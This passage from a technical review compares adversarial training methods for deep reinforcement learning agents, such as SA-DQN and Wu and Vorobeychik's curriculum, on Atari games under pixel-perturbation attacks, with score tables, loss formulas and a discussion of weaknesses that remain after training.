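This DQN also kept its skill on unperturbed Pong frames, whereas Behzadan and Munir's 2017 agents lost much of theirs when the attack perturbed every frame. The reversed attack alters frames without causing many mistakes during play, so such mistakes may have caused much of the loss in 2017. But Fischer and colleagues kept the best version from each run, which could hide a later decline.

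### A penalty added to the usual target

Zhang and colleagues' method, SA-DQN, needs only one network. It keeps the ordinary DQN loss with its clean target and adds the penalty described earlier, which grows when a perturbation makes another action score higher than the preferred one. They multiplied the penalty by a constant between 0.005 and 0.02.

The penalty depends on the worst permitted version of each frame. One version of SA-DQN searches for it with PGD, which may miss it. The other uses *convex relaxation*, which replaces each nonlinear unit in the network with simpler limits to give an upper bound on how far another action's estimated value could exceed that of the original choice. Training then reduces this bound, which covers perturbations that a search would miss. These scores are averages over 50 games, with ten-step PGD at a budget of 1/255.

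| Game | PGD version, clean | PGD version, attacked | Relaxation version, clean | Relaxation version, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,245.2 | 1,006.0 | 1,235.4 | 1,232.4 |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 | 20,402 | 44,638 | 44,732 |

The PGD version is the better comparison for the failed 50% baseline because it also learned from perturbations found by an attack and trained for the same number of frames. It kept its full score on Pong but lost 19% on BankHeist, 30% on Freeway and 40% on RoadRunner. The relaxation version lost almost nothing, even against a 50-step attack. Searching for bad frames was enough to prevent the agent's collapse, and bounding them closed most of the remaining gap.

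Zhang and colleagues also reported higher scores than Fischer and colleagues in most games. Much of that difference comes from the underlying agents. On BankHeist, for example, Fischer and colleagues' ordinary DQN scored 222 without an attack, while Zhang and colleagues' scored 1,308. The student scores in the comparison also came from a four-step test of agents trained under the reversed attack.

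### An adversarially trained DQN that resisted PGD on Pong

The strongest evidence against dismissing adversarial training altogether comes from a baseline in Wu and Vorobeychik's *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022). To show that their own method was better, they adversarially trained DQNs in what they called the standard way. Some of these agents won at Pong under PGD with a budget of 10/255, ten times the budget that had defeated the 2020 baseline.

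"Standard" is misleading here, because the procedure differs from the early ones in several ways. Training started from a DQN that already played well and lasted 4.5 million frames. For each observation, the program looked for a perturbation δ that minimises

$$\sum_b p(b \mid s + \delta)\, Q(s, b; \theta^-)$$

This is the value the agent can expect if it chooses its action on the attacked frame, where the target network estimates that value at the true frame. Unlike ordinary FGSM, the attack therefore pushes the agent toward bad actions rather than nearly equivalent ones. It took a single gradient step from a random starting point, large enough to move almost every pixel to the limit of its budget.

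The program stored δ in the replay buffer along with the transition. In training, it combined the ordinary DQN loss with this adversarial loss:

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-) - Q(s + \delta, a; \theta)\right)^2 + \sum_{b \neq a}\left(Q(s, b; \theta) - Q(s + \delta, b; \theta)\right)^2$$

The first term trains the network to predict the usual target from the attacked frame. That target uses the true next observation. For the actions the agent didn't take, the second term trains the network to give the same values as on the clean frame.

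In the invented Pong transition from earlier, the agent moved down and the clean target was 0.495. On the attacked frame, the adversarial loss pulls the value of down from 0.70 towards 0.495 and the value of up from 0.55 towards 0.90, so one transition corrects both values. Storing the attacked frame as the input would have corrected only the value of down, the action the agent took.

The weight on the adversarial loss rose from zero at the start of training to half by the end. Wu and Vorobeychik also increased the budget gradually within each run of their own method. They treated the baseline as a special case of that method, so the baseline may have had the same increase. The paper doesn't specify whether the agent chose its training actions based on clean or attacked frames.

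They trained three Pong agents at each of three budgets and tested them with four attacks: 30-step PGD and three versions of the one-step attack, two of which tried 1,000 random starting points per frame. The table gives each agent's lowest average score at a test budget of 10/255.

| Budget in training | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | −21.0 | −16.7 | −17.7 |
| 20/255 | 7.1 | 18.3 | −13.6 |
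| 25/255 | 9.9 | −16.9 | 18.0 |

All nine agents still scored above 20 on unperturbed frames. Four of them also won under attack, whereas an undefended DQN and SA-DQN both lost every point, though SA-DQN had been trained only for perturbations of size 1/255.

All four winners had trained with at least twice the test budget. At their full training budget, agents often resisted the one-step FGSM attack but failed against PGD. One agent trained at 20/255 scored 20.4, close to the maximum, under FGSM at that budget and −17.9 under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have missed this weakness. Mądry and colleagues had found the same pattern in classifiers trained with FGSM at large budgets.

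Success also depended on the game. On Freeway, all nine agents scored practically zero at 10/255. At 5/255, the representative agent for BankHeist kept 129 of its 1,271 points, and the one for RoadRunner kept about half of its 39,890. Both lost almost everything at 10/255. This kind of training sometimes works, but it is unreliable.

Adversarial training was much more reliable with PPO. In FruitBot, a game in which the agent collects fruit and avoids other objects, ordinary PPO scored 30.2 without an attack and −0.7 under 30-step PGD at 20/255. The representative adversarially trained agent scored 31.1 without an attack and 24.4 under the same attack, and none of the nine agents collapsed. As with the DQNs, the loss combined clean and attacked frames. The PPO failures of 2020 were therefore not inevitable, although playing FruitBot is very different from controlling a simulated robot.

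### Raising the budget and keeping the best run

Wu and Vorobeychik designed their own method to work despite the unreliability. It starts with an agent that can already handle a perturbation budget of 3/255, then raises the training budget by 1/255 at a time. At each budget, it trains several agents, usually three, from the best one so far and keeps the best. A faster version skips budgets the agent can already handle. Mandlekar and colleagues had also strengthened their attack gradually, but by making it more frequent.

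On Pong, the whole process was run three times for each of the two versions. All six final agents scored at least 20.1 under the strongest of the four attacks, with a perturbation budget of 25/255.

The full version needed 66 training runs on Pong, or nearly 300 million frames, while each baseline agent had one run of 4.5 million frames. The version that skips budgets needed about 19 runs, or 87 million frames.

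But more training can't be the whole explanation. Wu and Vorobeychik also tested a simple curriculum that raised the budget in the same small steps but ran only once at each. It needs 25 runs to reach 25/255, more than the skipping version used. Two of its three Pong agents did well at 10/255, but all three lost every point at 20/255. Keeping the best of several runs probably made the difference, because a bad run then can't spoil later ones. The simple curriculum also started from an ordinary DQN instead of a partly robust one, so the comparison doesn't settle this.

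The study also found a weakness in tests that rely on PGD. Some agents had *obfuscated gradients*, which were close to zero or pointed in directions that didn't help the attacker, even though harmful perturbations existed. One Pong agent, trained with bounds instead of attacked frames, kept a perfect score of 21.0 under 30-step PGD at 20/255, but the one-step attack with many random starts cut its score to −20.9. A good score under PGD alone is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, including for the student networks of 2019.

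A high score under attack can also mean that the game is too easy. Wu and Vorobeychik left out CoinRun because an agent repeating a single action scored about as well as a robust agent at any attack budget. Freeway may have a milder version of this problem. SA-DQN, trained for a budget of 1/255, scored 19.3, 19.3 and 20.0 there at budgets of 10, 15 and 20/255, which is odd if the agent was responding to its observations.

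### What the comparisons can separate

The methods that worked differ from the early ones in several respects at once, and also from one another.

| | Fischer and colleagues' student | SA-DQN, PGD version | Wu and Vorobeychik's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network learns on attacked frames | The Q-network's action on the clean frame | To keep its own action from the clean frame | The clean target, and its own clean values for other actions |
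| Perturbations | Fresh at every update | Fresh at every update | Stored with the transition |
| Starting point | Untrained networks | Untrained network, with the penalty added later | Trained DQN |
| Budget in training | 0.004 | Raised gradually to 1/255 | 10/255 to 25/255 |

The differences rule out some simple explanations. Training can work without a second network, as it did for SA-DQN and the 2022 baseline, and without a multi-step attack, at least at small budgets. It can also reuse stored perturbations, as the 2022 baseline did, though Wu and Vorobeychik limited the buffer to 50,000 transitions to keep the perturbations reasonably up to date. A buffer of a million might have worked less well.

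All three methods also rely on the action a network ranks highest, or on its values. If wrong labels were a serious obstacle, they should have hindered these methods too.

In all three, the network trains on attacked frames, but the correct answer comes from clean ones. The early DQN experiments probably never did both. Behzadan and Munir's training targets seem to have been incorrect, and the 2020 baseline may never have learned from an attacked frame.

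This is the simplest explanation of the results, but no one has tested it directly. The successful methods also introduced the attack more gently or started from a better agent. The DQN trained under the reversed attack is a partial counterexample, because it probably learned from altered targets yet played Pong well and gained some resistance. Altered targets may do little harm if the attack leaves the best action ranked first.

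### Weaknesses that moved

Agents that pass these tests still have weaknesses. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) examined SA-DQN agents with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the chosen action. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the attack found such perturbations within the budget of 1/255. They were smoother and broader than the perturbations that worked on ordinary agents, which contained more fine detail, so training had shifted the agents' sensitivity towards a different kind of pattern.

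Korkmaz concluded that the attack had overcome a certified defence, but this is hard to reconcile with the certificates, which cover every action Zhang and colleagues' Freeway agent took during the test games. Korkmaz may have attacked the PGD version, which has no certified actions, or used frames that never came up in those games, but the paper doesn't specify the version. The RoadRunner result doesn't conflict with the certificates, because more than half the actions in that game were uncertified. Korkmaz's results also don't contradict the high scores under attack, because they measure whether an action changed rather than how many points the agent lost.

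Korkmaz also set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much value the agent would lose if this changed its action. The harmful pixels were often in different places for the two kinds of agent. In RoadRunner, an ordinary agent was sensitive to several rows of the image, while an SA-DQN agent was sensitive to a single column. In BankHeist, part of the pattern was much the same for both.

The sensitivity of SA-DQN agents was also concentrated in fewer pixels. Korkmaz measured the spread as the sum of the losses divided by their Euclidean length, which equals $\sqrt{n}$ when $n$ pixels matter equally. On Pong, this ratio fell from 49.8 to 1.95, equivalent to going from about 2,500 pixels to about four. This could be an improvement, because the ratio doesn't measure how large the losses are. Setting a bright pixel to zero is also a far larger change than the budget used in training. Robustness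 to tiny changes everywhere doesn't guarantee robustness to a large change in one place, such as the fake ball that Huang and colleagues' ℓ1 attack added to Pong.

Later work by Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training moves only some of an agent's weaknesses. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a 2022 study which found that adversarially trained agents are still highly sensitive in directions similar to those of ordinary agents. Korkmaz's *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) then compared adversarial perturbations with more natural changes to the image. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* summarises the result as evidence that certified adversarial training limits how well agents generalise. Training can therefore make an agent safer against attacks that change pixels by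 one brightness step, but worse at handling ordinary variation.

More recent methods kept the changes that helped, such as the true-state targets of Nakanishi and colleagues and the gradual penalty in the 2026 path-finding method.

Agents may also fail too badly to learn when an attacker changes the environment rather than their observations. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied agents in the cooking game Overcooked after an attacker had placed extra onions or dishes in the kitchen. The agent sees these objects correctly, but they can still disable it. Wang and Liu point out that adversarial training may then fail because the agent earns no rewards to learn from.

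Wang and Liu's solution is to train the agent in two stages. It first learns by imitation to behave in the altered kitchen roughly as it did in the normal one, then continues with reinforcement learning. In the imitation stage, as with Fischer and colleagues' student, the labels come from situations the attacker hasn't touched. Wang and Liu found that the two stages together made agents much more robust to the added objects.
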